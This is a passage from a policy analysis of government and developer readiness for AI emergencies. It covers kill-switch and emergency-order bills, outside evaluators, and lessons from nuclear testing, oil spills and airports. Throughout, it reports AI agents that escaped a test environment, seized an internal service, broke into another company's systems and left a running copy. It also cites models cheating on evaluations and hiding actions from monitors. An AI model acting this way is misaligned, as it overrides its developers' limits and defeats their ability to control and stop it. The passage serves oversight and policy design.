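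The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has identified a similar gap in the United Kingdom. It wants ministers to have the legal power, in an AI emergency, to compel companies to share information and to restrict access to a model. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already allows temporary emergency regulations, but the conditions are strict, and the government did not use the Act's emergency powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic. To use new powers, ministers would need technical advisers who can tell them quickly what to demand, and the AI Security Institute could provide that advice. But a British order would have had little effect on a test that an American company was running on computers outside Britain.

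### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give the US government a power designed for such cases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office defines a critical safety incident to include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. Loss of control counts even if no one is injured, so the July break-in would probably have qualified. The summary gives no deadline for developers' reports, but a licensed evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

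The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary decision and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger were too urgent. A developer that broke an order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

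An order requires a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The July break-in caused far less harm than that. An official could still argue that agents able to take over one company's systems might do much more damage to another's, and OpenAI could reply that its model was already contained. The Secretary would have to prove the case at a hearing, and the bill does not fund the expert staff needed to do so.

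The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would help developers by making clear who could stop their work and how to appeal. A clear procedure would improve on how the government blocked Anthropic's models in June. However, if the Commerce Department had no qualified staff on the day of an emergency, no other agency could restrict a model on those grounds. Representatives Lieu and Moran proposed a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, in the days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Lieu's office.

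### Drafting a readiness standard

None of these proposals fully specifies how the government would prove that it can respond. A readiness standard would do so in four parts: an action that someone must be able to perform, a time limit, an exercise to test the ability, and a consequence for failing. A clause for an AI testing center might read as follows:

> (a) A developer shall notify the Center within 4 hours after its staff find evidence that an AI system has used a computer or network without authorization, whether or not anyone was harmed. (b) The Center shall at all times be able to get such a notice to a qualified duty officer within 1 hour, have three technical responders examining the evidence within 12 hours, and advise the Secretary in writing within 24 hours whether to stop the system. (c) The Comptroller General shall test this ability twice a year without warning, at least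 once on a weekend, and shall include cases in which the right decision is to stop the system. (d) If the Center fails a test, the Secretary shall inform Congress within 3 days, bring in qualified staff from other agencies under standing agreements, and arrange a new test within 30 days. A reserve of $2 million shall remain available for this purpose until spent.

The July case helps test the claims in the first paragraph. The table compares the case with a law that requires a report only after an outside organization is harmed.

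| What OpenAI's staff knew | Date | Time from start of break-in | Notice due under the sample clause? | Notice due if the law requires outside harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents had internet access that the rules forbade | About May 26 | 46 days before | Yes | No |
| Suspicious network activity came from the tests | June 27 | 14 days before | Yes | No |
| Agents had taken control of an internal service | July 5 | 6 days before | Yes | No |
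| Unusual activity had set off a new alarm | July 19 | 8 days after | Yes | No |
| The evidence pointed to Hugging Face | July 20 | 9 days after | Yes | Yes |

What triggers a report matters much more here than the deadline's length. Under a law based on outside harm, a 24-hour deadline would have produced a report on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly anyway. Cutting the deadline to one hour would not have helped Hugging Face, because the break-in had ended a week earlier.

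If the clock had instead started on July 5 at 19:50 UTC, when OpenAI's responders opened a security incident, the notice would have been due by 23:50. A duty officer would have seen it by 00:50 on July 6, the responders would have been at work by 11:50, and the Secretary would have received advice by 23:50 that day. OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7, so the Secretary would have had the advice just in time to question that decision.

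The advice might still have been bad. OpenAI's own staff knew the system far better than any official would have, and on June 27 they saw no need to stop. The exercises in paragraph (c) test the decision as well as the speed because a drill that measured only how fast someone answered the telephone would have missed this failure.

The best argument against such a broad trigger is the risk of false alarms, because models often break rules during testing. CNAS cites a METR finding that, on METR's hardest tasks, at least one in six successful completions by leading models involved cheating. If developers sent the center hundreds of notices a week, three responders could not examine them all within 12 hours, and staff might begin to ignore them. The clause limits the number of notices by covering only unauthorized use of computers and networks, but that number would still be hard to predict.

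Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a full report once the incident is over. They think deadlines could be more relaxed for many incidents, including the July break-in, so that engineers can concentrate on repairs. This is reasonable for the full report but less convincing for the first notice, since the break-in came only six days after the July 5 discovery.

The clause also gives no power to act on the advice it provides. On July 5 that activity had caused no known harm to anyone outside OpenAI, and the FRONTIER Act's threshold for an emergency order would have been very hard to meet. Congress could add a narrower power to pause a particular test for 72 hours while responders examine the evidence. This would burden a developer far less than a 45-day order, so a lower threshold would be easier to justify.

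### Readiness to test nuclear weapons

For decades, the United States had a duty to stay ready to resume atmospheric nuclear tests, though it hoped not to. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had ended these tests. To win support for the treaty, President Kennedy accepted four safeguards proposed by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. One was to maintain the facilities and resources needed to resume atmospheric testing promptly if national security required it. The government kept Johnston Atoll, a remote Pacific test site, available for this purpose. The mission ended after Congress provided no money for it in 1993.

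The commitment lasted about 30 years under presidents of both parties, but "promptly" was not a standard auditors could measure. An atoll with a runway and a few caretakers could meet the commitment on paper long after the people who knew how to run a test had retired.

The United States conducted underground nuclear tests until September 1992. The next year President Clinton directed the Energy Department to remain able to resume them within two to three years. In 2002 the department's inspector general warned that this ability was at risk, partly because experienced staff were leaving. The ability had declined even though the order was in force and the test site was open.

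Congress then set a stricter limit in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2004, which required the Secretary of Energy to be able to resume underground testing within 18 months, starting in October 2006. But the act also let the Secretary choose a different period and explain the choice to Congress. Appropriators were reluctant to spend heavily on a faster schedule until the department met its existing 24-month goal.

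The department's plan for fiscal year 2018 estimated that a simple test would take 6 to 10 months if the government waived some of its usual requirements. A test with full instruments would take 24 to 36 months, and a test to develop a new capability would take five years. The department could therefore claim to need much less than 18 months or much more, depending on what counted as a test.

An AI clause could fail in the same way. If it required only "an assessment" within 24 hours, an official could satisfy it with a page of guesses. It would need to specify what evidence responders must examine and what decision their advice must support. It would also give little protection if the Secretary could extend the 24-hour deadline, because the Secretary is the official most likely to want more time.

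The nuclear program could rehearse parts of an underground test, but it could not prove its whole capacity without exploding a weapon. An AI center can run a complete drill at modest cost, using a model deliberately set up to misbehave, so it has less excuse for relying on a written declaration of readiness.

### Two lapses in cyber defense

A response team also relies on services and laws that others maintain. Defenders around the world use the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, which gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. Without these numbers, two companies could struggle to tell whether they were fixing the same flaw. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs the program under a contract with CISA.

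On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that the contract would expire the next day. CISA extended it for 11 months at the last moment, and the numbering did not stop. The program came within a day of losing its funding because an ordinary contract was running out. No official had announced a decision to end it, and many of the people who depended on it learned of the danger only from MITRE's letter. A readiness rule could require an agency to renew or replace such a contract at least six months before it ends, and to tell users if it misses that date.

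The second case, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, did lapse. It expired at the end of September 2025, just as the government shut down. The act protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack with each other or the government, and gives them some protection under antitrust and public records law. After it expired, companies could still share information through the existing systems, but their lawyers had new reason to object.

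Congress revived the law in November 2025, in the bill that ended the shutdown, but only until January 30, 2026. A later spending law extended it to September 30, 2026, so it was in force in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their evidence and discovered that they were investigating the same incident. That month, CNAS proposed that Congress widen the law to cover AI risks explicitly, including models that act against their developers' intentions. A permanent extension would be at least as useful. If a similar break-in happened during a lapse, a company's lawyers might spend the first day deciding whether to send the logs, leaving three government responders with nothing to examine.

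## Requiring AI developers to maintain safety capabilities

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, only OpenAI could shut them down, because they were running on its research systems. Even a well-staffed government center would have had to ask the company to act. Much of the capacity to respond to an AI incident therefore belongs to developers, and it can lapse inside a company as easily as inside an agency. Managers may disband a safety team, reassign its computers to a product launch, or fail to repair a shutdown tool that breaks when the software around it changes.

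Suppose a developer needs an on-call team able to shut down its main model within an hour. If the law requires only a published plan, the developer just has to describe the team on its website. If the law requires it to maintain the capability, it is in breach once the team has too few people to do the job, but it can keep selling the model while it recruits. If maintaining the capability is a condition of operating the model, the developer must stop or restrict the model until the team has enough people again, so slow recruiting costs it sales.

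### The AI Kill Switch Act

The clearest American proposal for a duty to maintain safety capabilities is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. By October it had 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, according to PRIA's bill-tracking page. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, but that Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends.

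Lieu's office posted the bill's July 13 text. The version introduced ten days later has the same long title, according to the House's official record, and the same thresholds, deadlines and fines, according to PRIA's summary.

The bill applies to AI systems built with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It imposes duties on companies that operate such a system or build it into a product, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Reed Smith lawyer Nikki Bhargava said this coverage is broader than that of the state laws because it includes companies that build products on someone else's model. She expected few companies to reach the revenue threshold.

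A new company could sell a very powerful first model for months before the duties applied. If it released the model in February 2027 and earned $3 billion by December, it would have no duties until January 2028, because the test is based on the previous year. Established developers would qualify through their older models. The bill's wording could also cover unreleased models, because a company that qualifies through one model must be able to stop any "covered technology of such covered entity". Broadband Breakfast reads the bill more narrowly, as covering only systems offered to third parties.

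Each company would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The sponsors' press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), adds the ability to slow a system down, but the bill's posted text only obliges the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to consider requiring that, along with other intermediate steps such as disabling one of a model's abilities or moving users to an earlier version. Intermediate steps matter because a hospital or a power company may depend on the model, and an official who can only shut it down completely may hesitate to act.

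None of this would bind a company until DHS, acting through the director of CISA, wrote the rules. They would be due 90 days after enactment and again every year, along with updated definitions of the companies and systems covered. Yearly rules could keep pace with the technology, but they would also make developers' duties depend on an agency that former officials already consider short of resources. The timetable is also awkward because the binding rules would be due before CISA's voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. If the president signed the bill on January 2, 2027, the rules would be due on April 2 and the standards on July 1.

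### Incidents, orders and fines

A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The term includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system that hides its abilities or actions from a monitor, and a loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. OpenAI linked its tests to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, so this deadline would have let it wait until August 4 to report, three weeks after the break-in ended.

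Under the bill, the developer might not have had to report the July break-in, because the bill excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* concluded that such an event would not appear to trigger the bill's emergency power. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment. The sponsors, who present the bill as an answer to the break-in, could remove the doubt by ending the exclusion as soon as a system leaves the test environment.

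After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take any of the four actions. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, which would not suspend the order, and could later go to a federal appeals court. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The bill also forgives some violations if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them. PRIA describes these as minor technical violations, but the posted text covers a trivial violation "or a technical defect that results in a violation", and it does not require the defect to be small. The provision could therefore cover a defect that stopped a shutdown system from working at all.

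### A switch that nobody has to test

After a company confirms that it has carried out an emergency order, DHS must verify this by audit, inspection or other technical review. The posted text doesn't require any test before an emergency. PRIA's summary doesn't mention one either, but it could have left one out, so Congress should check the final text for such a requirement before voting.

The missing test makes the 30-day allowance much more important. Suppose an engineer changes how a developer's servers restart, and the shutdown command stops working in March. Nobody tries the command until DHS issues an order in November. The company discovers the defect that day and repairs it two weeks later. It had no working switch for eight months, but it could argue that it never violated the duty to maintain one because it corrected a technical defect within 30 days of discovery. It might even make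 the same argument about its failure to obey the order. The allowance therefore gives companies a reason not to test their switches, since a company that never tests would never discover a defect.

The copy that OpenAI overlooked until July 29 suggests that such failures are realistic. A drill in which staff had to find and stop every copy might have exposed the problem earlier. Large developers run models on thousands of machines, often in other companies' data centers, and a command that stops a model on the main service may miss copies on a research cluster.

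DHS could fill part of the gap by investigating a company whose switch it doubted, or by writing a testing requirement into its yearly rules on the theory that a company cannot show it "maintains" a capability it has never used. A clause in the statute would be safer, because a later Secretary could drop the rule and decline to investigate.

UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) sets out an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, drafted by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, that would let ministers make regulations giving themselves power to shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. The regulations would have to require data center operators to install the equipment needed to comply with a shutdown order, and to hold "regular emergency exercises" proving that they could receive and carry one out. After a shutdown, a data center could not resume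 work until its operator had reported the incident and acted to prevent another. Failure to comply would be a criminal offense. An order to a data center might work if the developer's own shutdown mechanism failed, though shutting down one data center would not stop copies of the system running elsewhere.

MPs debated the proposal on June 16, along with an amendment that would have made essential services test their security regularly and show regulators the results on request, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones has proposed similar emergency powers in the House of Lords.

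Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, objects to the whole approach. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he predicts that companies would do the minimum the government required and stop competing on safety, producing "a sort of false baseline of safety". He also doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. The first criticism applies strongly to an untested switch, which a company could advertise as proof of safety. A surprise drill would make it harder to meet the minimum through paperwork alone. The second criticism is harder to answer, because the bill requires an official to consult two other departments, and AI agents can do a great deal of damage in the hours that takes. Much of the bill's value would come from giving the company a working switch it could use on its own.

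Bhargava expects opposition over cost as well, because shutdown functions are expensive to build and some existing systems lack them. But she reports that some companies already ask for similar functions in their contracts with AI vendors, so developers may have to build some of them anyway.

### What European and state law already requires

Lieu's office is right that no American law requires developers to keep a working off switch, but European and state laws impose related duties, mostly in general terms.

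Article 55 of the EU's AI Act places a continuing duty on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate serious risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The EU's code of practice describes one way to fulfill this duty. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models whose abilities or reach create "systemic risk", roughly the same frontier models that American bills cover. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

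The code contains the most direct rule on safety staff in any of these laws. Companies that sign it commit to "allocating appropriate resources", including staff, money, information and computing power, to the people responsible for managing serious risks. They must also assign responsibility for oversight and monitoring, and protect whistleblowers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A company that dissolved its testing team and did not replace it would have trouble arguing that its remaining resources were "appropriate". But the code sets no minimum, so a cut from 40 testers to 20 would be much harder to challenge.

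The code also sets something close to a condition of operation, since a company "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. But the company makes this determination itself, and it assesses the model's risk rather than its own safety capacity. A developer could lose half its incident responders and keep selling a model it still considered acceptably safe.

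Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The four duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs. They took effect in August 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, enforceable since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company approaches, among other things, "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" and the internal governance that puts its plans into effect. The law sets no requirement for staff or computing power.

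The words "implement" and "comply with" make this stronger than a duty to publish. If a company promises a 24-hour response team in its framework and then stops maintaining one, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the company writes its own framework and can remove the promise. After a major change, it has 30 days to publish the new framework and its reasons. A company could therefore remove the promise before cutting the team, and a company that never promised a team would not violate its framework by lacking one.

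New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. It required a safety protocol that would "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance", and it prohibited releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

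Congress might replace the state duties before they have had much effect. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The proposal described in Representative Trahan's November summary would instead keep state laws that are more protective than the federal rules, Broadband Breakfast reports. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would not make up for the loss of state duties, because a missing safety team is not by itself the imminent catastrophic risk that such orders require.

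### Promises that companies withdrew

Some developers have promised more than the law requires. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to study how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company made an unusually specific commitment, saying it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research. That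 could be a sensible way to organize safety research, but outsiders could not check whether the 20 percent still existed, because no single team was entitled to it.

Anthropic went further in 2023 by adopting a safety policy that committed it to pause training or release if a model's dangerous abilities outgrew the company's safeguards. In February 2026, it replaced this with a policy that separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports, but it no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall short.

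Anthropic explained that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not have helped anyone. The explanation is plausible, but it also points to a weakness of every voluntary condition, which is that a company has the strongest reason to abandon its promise when competitors are moving fastest, and that may also be when the safeguards matter most. A law that binds all the leading developers removes much of that reason, but not the pressure from competitors in countries the law cannot reach.

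In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But the accord that leading AI companies signed with President Trump that month is voluntary. It relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Companies' separate promises to show new models to the government before release do not require a kill switch either, as the German broadcaster DW points out, so a company could keep all these promises without being able to stop its own model.

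### Oil spills: a capability on paper

Governments have imposed each kind of duty on other industries, and more than one kind on offshore oil. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress required oil companies to write response plans and to "ensure by contract or other means" that people and equipment would be available for a worst-case spill. It combined this duty to maintain capacity with a condition of operation, under which a facility could not lawfully handle oil without an approved plan.

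Both failed on April 20, 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. BP's plan for the Gulf, which federal regulators had approved, discussed protecting walruses, which do not live there. It also listed equipment able to recover almost 500,000 barrels of oil a day. The well released roughly a tenth of that each day, but skimming boats recovered only about 3 percent of the spilled oil, by the federal government's estimate.

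The more serious gap was that BP had no device ready to close a well at the seabed, under about 5,000 feet of water. Its engineers had to design and try several while the oil flowed, and they took 87 days to stop it. Regulators had enforced the condition by checking a document, so BP could meet it without having the equipment it later needed.

In November 2010, the government began requiring operators seeking deepwater drilling permits to show that they could obtain and deploy equipment to contain a blowout at the seabed. Regulators issued the first permit under this requirement in February 2011, after the operator had arranged access to a containment system. By then, about ten months after the explosion, two industry groups had equipment ready. Four large oil companies had committed $1 billion to one of the groups.

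Regulators also began testing the equipment. In 2012 they ordered a drill in which a crew lowered a capping device, which seals a leaking well, to the seabed in nearly 7,000 feet of water. A 2016 rule required regular tests of these devices. It also required operators to contact regulators and reassess their ability to contain a blowout whenever approved equipment went out of service. No deepwater blowout on the scale of BP's has tested the system since, so the drills remain the best evidence that it works, and they are far better evidence than BP's plan was.

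### Vaccine factories on standby

In 2012 the US health department signed contracts for three centers that would develop vaccines and keep factories ready for a pandemic. The aim was to produce 50 million doses of flu vaccine within four months of an outbreak. When Covid-19 arrived, the government agreed to pay one contractor, Emergent BioSolutions, $628 million, largely to reserve space at its Baltimore plant and expand production.

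Emergent had the building but not enough trained people or adequate quality control to use it safely at full scale. A federal official warned of both problems in June 2020. In early 2021 workers contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, enough for up to 15 million doses, with material from AstraZeneca's vaccine, which the plant was also making. Production stopped for months. Congressional investigators later found that the company's failures had led to the loss of nearly 400 million doses, and the government ended the contract in November 2021.

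The government had paid for standby capacity without making the contractor prove it under realistic conditions, such as producing two vaccines at once. By the time the problems appeared, the government badly needed the factory and had little to gain by canceling the contract. The North Carolina plant in the same program made flu vaccine for the ordinary market every year, so its staff had regular practice. The comparison is imperfect because the government did not rely on that plant for Covid vaccines.

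An AI developer could easily repeat Emergent's mistake. It might reserve computers for emergency safety tests and assign ten employees to run them, but never have those employees test two models in the same week.

### Fire crews at airports

Airport firefighting is the clearest example of a safety capability required as a condition of operation. US airports with scheduled airline service must have fire trucks and firefighting chemicals suited to the length of the planes they serve. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks an airport to demonstrate its response time, at least one truck must reach the midpoint of the farthest runway used by airlines and begin spraying within three minutes of the alarm. Firefighters must also take part in a live-fire drill every 12 months.

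If a required fire truck breaks down, the airport must immediately replace it with one at least as capable. If it cannot, it must notify the FAA and the airlines. After 48 hours without a replacement, it must limit flights to planes that its remaining trucks can protect, unless the FAA allows otherwise. Smaller planes can usually keep flying, but the loss of larger ones gives the airport a strong reason to keep a spare truck.

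The rule put fire trucks on the runway quickly when an Asiana Airlines jet crashed at San Francisco in 2013, but it could not guarantee enough firefighters or good decisions once the trucks arrived. Firefighters rescued five passengers who could not get out on their own. Federal investigators credited the airport's large crew and pointed out that the FAA set no minimum crew size. Fire trucks also ran over a passenger lying outside the plane, who died.

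| Case | Proof required before an emergency | Consequence of a missing capability | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil spills before 2010 | An approved plan | None if regulators accepted the plan | Equipment recovered little oil, and the well flowed for 87 days |
| Oil spills after 2010 | Access to equipment, later with drills and regular tests | No drilling permit | Industry built containment systems in about ten months |
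| Standby vaccine plant | No full-scale production run | Possible loss of the contract | Contamination halted production |
| Airport fire cover | Timed responses and yearly fire drills | Fewer or smaller planes after 48 hours | Crews reached a major crash quickly |

The arrangements that worked better required a capability that someone could watch in action, and they withheld permission for part of the business when that capability was missing. It is unclear from these cases which feature mattered more, because the oil industry and the airports had both. The oil industry and the airports also had an easier task than AI developers, because burning planes behave much as they did 20 years ago, while a shutdown drill designed for today's AI agents may be useless against next year's.

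### A condition for AI developers

Breaching a condition of operation would cost a large developer far more than the Kill Switch Act's fines. A company earning $36.5 billion a year from its models takes in $100 million a day, so the maximum ordinary fine would be 2 percent of its daily revenue. It could reasonably decide to pay the fine for a few months while it rebuilt a shutdown team. A company that only just qualified would earn about $1.4 million a day, which is less than the same fine. A restriction on sales would affect both companies in proportion to their size.

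Congress could copy the airport rule's graduated approach, since halting every sale would often be too severe and could harm customers more than the missing team did. A developer that failed a shutdown drill might have 48 hours to fix the fault and pass another. If it failed again, it could keep serving existing customers but could not begin a larger training run, release a new model or give its agents new access to outside computers. Regulators would restrict the whole service only if the company still could not stop its model after, say, 30 days.

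Such a condition would also need limits on exceptions. The FAA can excuse an airport from the 48-hour limit, which is sensible when a snowstorm delays a spare truck. An AI regulator would face much more pressure to grant an exception if a failed drill threatened to delay a major release by a month. Congress could limit each exception to a few days and require the regulator to publish its reason, so that competitors who had passed their own drills could object.

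## Licensed outside evaluators and whether there are enough of them

A regulator that restricts a developer for failing a shutdown drill needs someone competent to judge the drill. Several proposals would require developers to hire outside assessors for this kind of work. That requirement would give evaluators paying customers for as long as the law lasts, so they wouldn't have to depend on grant renewals. The United States has required public companies to hire independent auditors since the 1930s, and a large profession depends on that demand. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that outside auditing already appeals to both the large AI developers and safety advocates.

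Few people today can assess a frontier AI model, whereas accountants were already numerous in the 1930s. Congress can set the date a duty begins, but training enough biologists to test models for weapons risks takes years.

### Who would need one under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would have the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to judge developers' safety practices. Only a "very large" frontier developer would have to retain one. Together with its affiliates, such a company must have earned more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. A company that had spent $15 billion but earned only $3 billion would be exempt, however capable its model. The June discussion draft set the revenue threshold at $500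 million, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A higher threshold makes a shortage of evaluators less likely but leaves out some powerful developers.

Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the same period need a yearly compliance audit, which checks whether the company followed its own published safety plan. An IVO has the harder job of judging whether the plan is good enough. It examines the plan, the company's governance, its monitoring and its response to the risks it detects, and it covers models that only the company's staff use. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an IVO would have to estimate benefits as well as dangers, which AI testing groups don't usually do.

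An IVO would report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. After a regular report, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. The bill does not directly require the developer to follow the recommendations, and a developer could release a model without a favorable report. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that championed the IVO model, welcomed the bill but asked Congress to give the government more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

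### Licenses, pay and independence

An applicant would send the Under Secretary a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could license the applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is "adequate to ensure" acceptable protection in the models it assesses. No evaluator can ensure that, so an official who read the words literally might never issue a license.

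The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. An IVO would also lose its license if new technology made its methods obsolete, which should push IVOs to keep improving. But if one new kind of model defeated a test the whole field relied on, every IVO could lose its license at about the same time.

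Officials may also hesitate to punish an evaluator they cannot replace. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large audit firms were left. In 2005 US prosecutors decided not to indict one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, and many observers thought fear of losing another firm had influenced the decision. An Under Secretary with three licensed IVOs would face similar pressure.

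The bill does not specify who pays an IVO, although the word "retain" implies that the developer does. Under the bill, a developer may pay its compliance auditor but may not tie the payment to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. For IVOs, the Under Secretary would write the conflict-of-interest rules, which could copy those for auditors or be looser, and would require each IVO to report its sources of funding and revenue. Even with strict rules, an IVO would depend on a few customers, much as a fee-funded regulator does. Congress could reduce that dependence by having developers pay into a common fund and letting the Under Secretary assign the evaluators.

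IVOs would be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. This could bring more evaluators into the market, since a single disaster might otherwise bankrupt a small one, but it also removes a reason to be careful. Fathom wants verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", but under this text their main risk would be losing their licenses rather than money.

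The bill also helps supply by letting an IVO subcontract part of an assessment. A ten-person biology group could contribute its expertise without becoming a full verification company, and the IVO would remain responsible for the result.

### If no evaluator is available

A very large developer's duty to retain an IVO begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement", or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as very large, whichever is later. If the president signed the bill on January 2, 2027, and the first license followed that October 1, the duty would begin on October 1, 2028. The bill sets no deadline for the first license, so the duty would never begin if no qualified organization applied or the Under Secretary approved none.

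The bill's one-year deadline begins for every very large developer as soon as there is a single IVO, even if that IVO has room for only one client. If five developers qualified and no other IVO appeared by the deadline, four would be in breach through no fault of their own and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The bill provides no waiver or extension for this situation. The US Attorney General could decline to sue, but state attorneys general who had opted in to receive IVO reports could still do so.

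The four companies could keep releasing models in the meantime. The bill forbids a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without registering with the Commerce Department, but not from doing so without an IVO. The Under Secretary could reduce demand for IVOs by raising the revenue and spending thresholds, but would have to justify the change based on the risk that developers present, and it could not take effect for at least 180 days.

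The Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, would report to Congress within a year of enactment and every year afterward on how many IVOs have licenses, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out of the market and how independent they are. In the example above, the first report would be due on January 2, 2028, nine months before the duty began. If it found a shortage, Congress would have time to amend the law, but the report would not by itself change anyone's obligations.

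### Government reviewers, unlicensed auditors and resident evaluators

Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would assign model reviews to the National Security Agency. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, so the agency would have more power than an IVO. Its review would be narrower, concentrating on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and radiological weapons, while an IVO would also examine whether a model might escape its developer's control.

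This design moves the shortage into government, and the developer can still release its model if the government misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes another proposal with the same feature, in which CAISI would test every frontier model before release. It argues that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish on time. But it also suggests that, with roughly five frontier labs to cover, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry starting from scratch.

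Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would make it much easier to become an evaluator. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them directly as long as the pay did not depend on the results, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. They would not need a license. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. That would probably avoid a shortage of registered evaluators, but it would provide no assurance that they are competent. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

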